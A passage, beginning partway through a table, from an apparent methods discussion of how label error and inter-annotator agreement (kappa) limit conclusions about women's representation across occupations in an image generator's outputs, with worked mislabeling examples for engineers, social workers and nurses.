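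| 2% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The generator draws few women engineers under every combination, even though kappa for these labels may be only 0.45. However, not every combination supports the claim that the true share is 5% rather than 10%.

The team can also calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain a result. Gupta and Brown measured 22% women among social workers, against 82% in the workforce. If the true share were also 82%, at least 73% of the women would have to have been mislabeled as men, which is implausible for a face-analysis program on clear portraits. If the labels instead showed 84% women among nurses, against 87% in the workforce, mislabeling 3.4% of the women would be enough to explain the gap.

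A comparison between occupations depends mainly on whether error rates could differ between them. The 10-point bias from the engineers example is too small to explain a 40-point gap, whatever the kappa. But it could account for all of a 10-point gap, even with a kappa of 1, unless known cases or hidden backgrounds showed that annotators label both occupations equally accurately.
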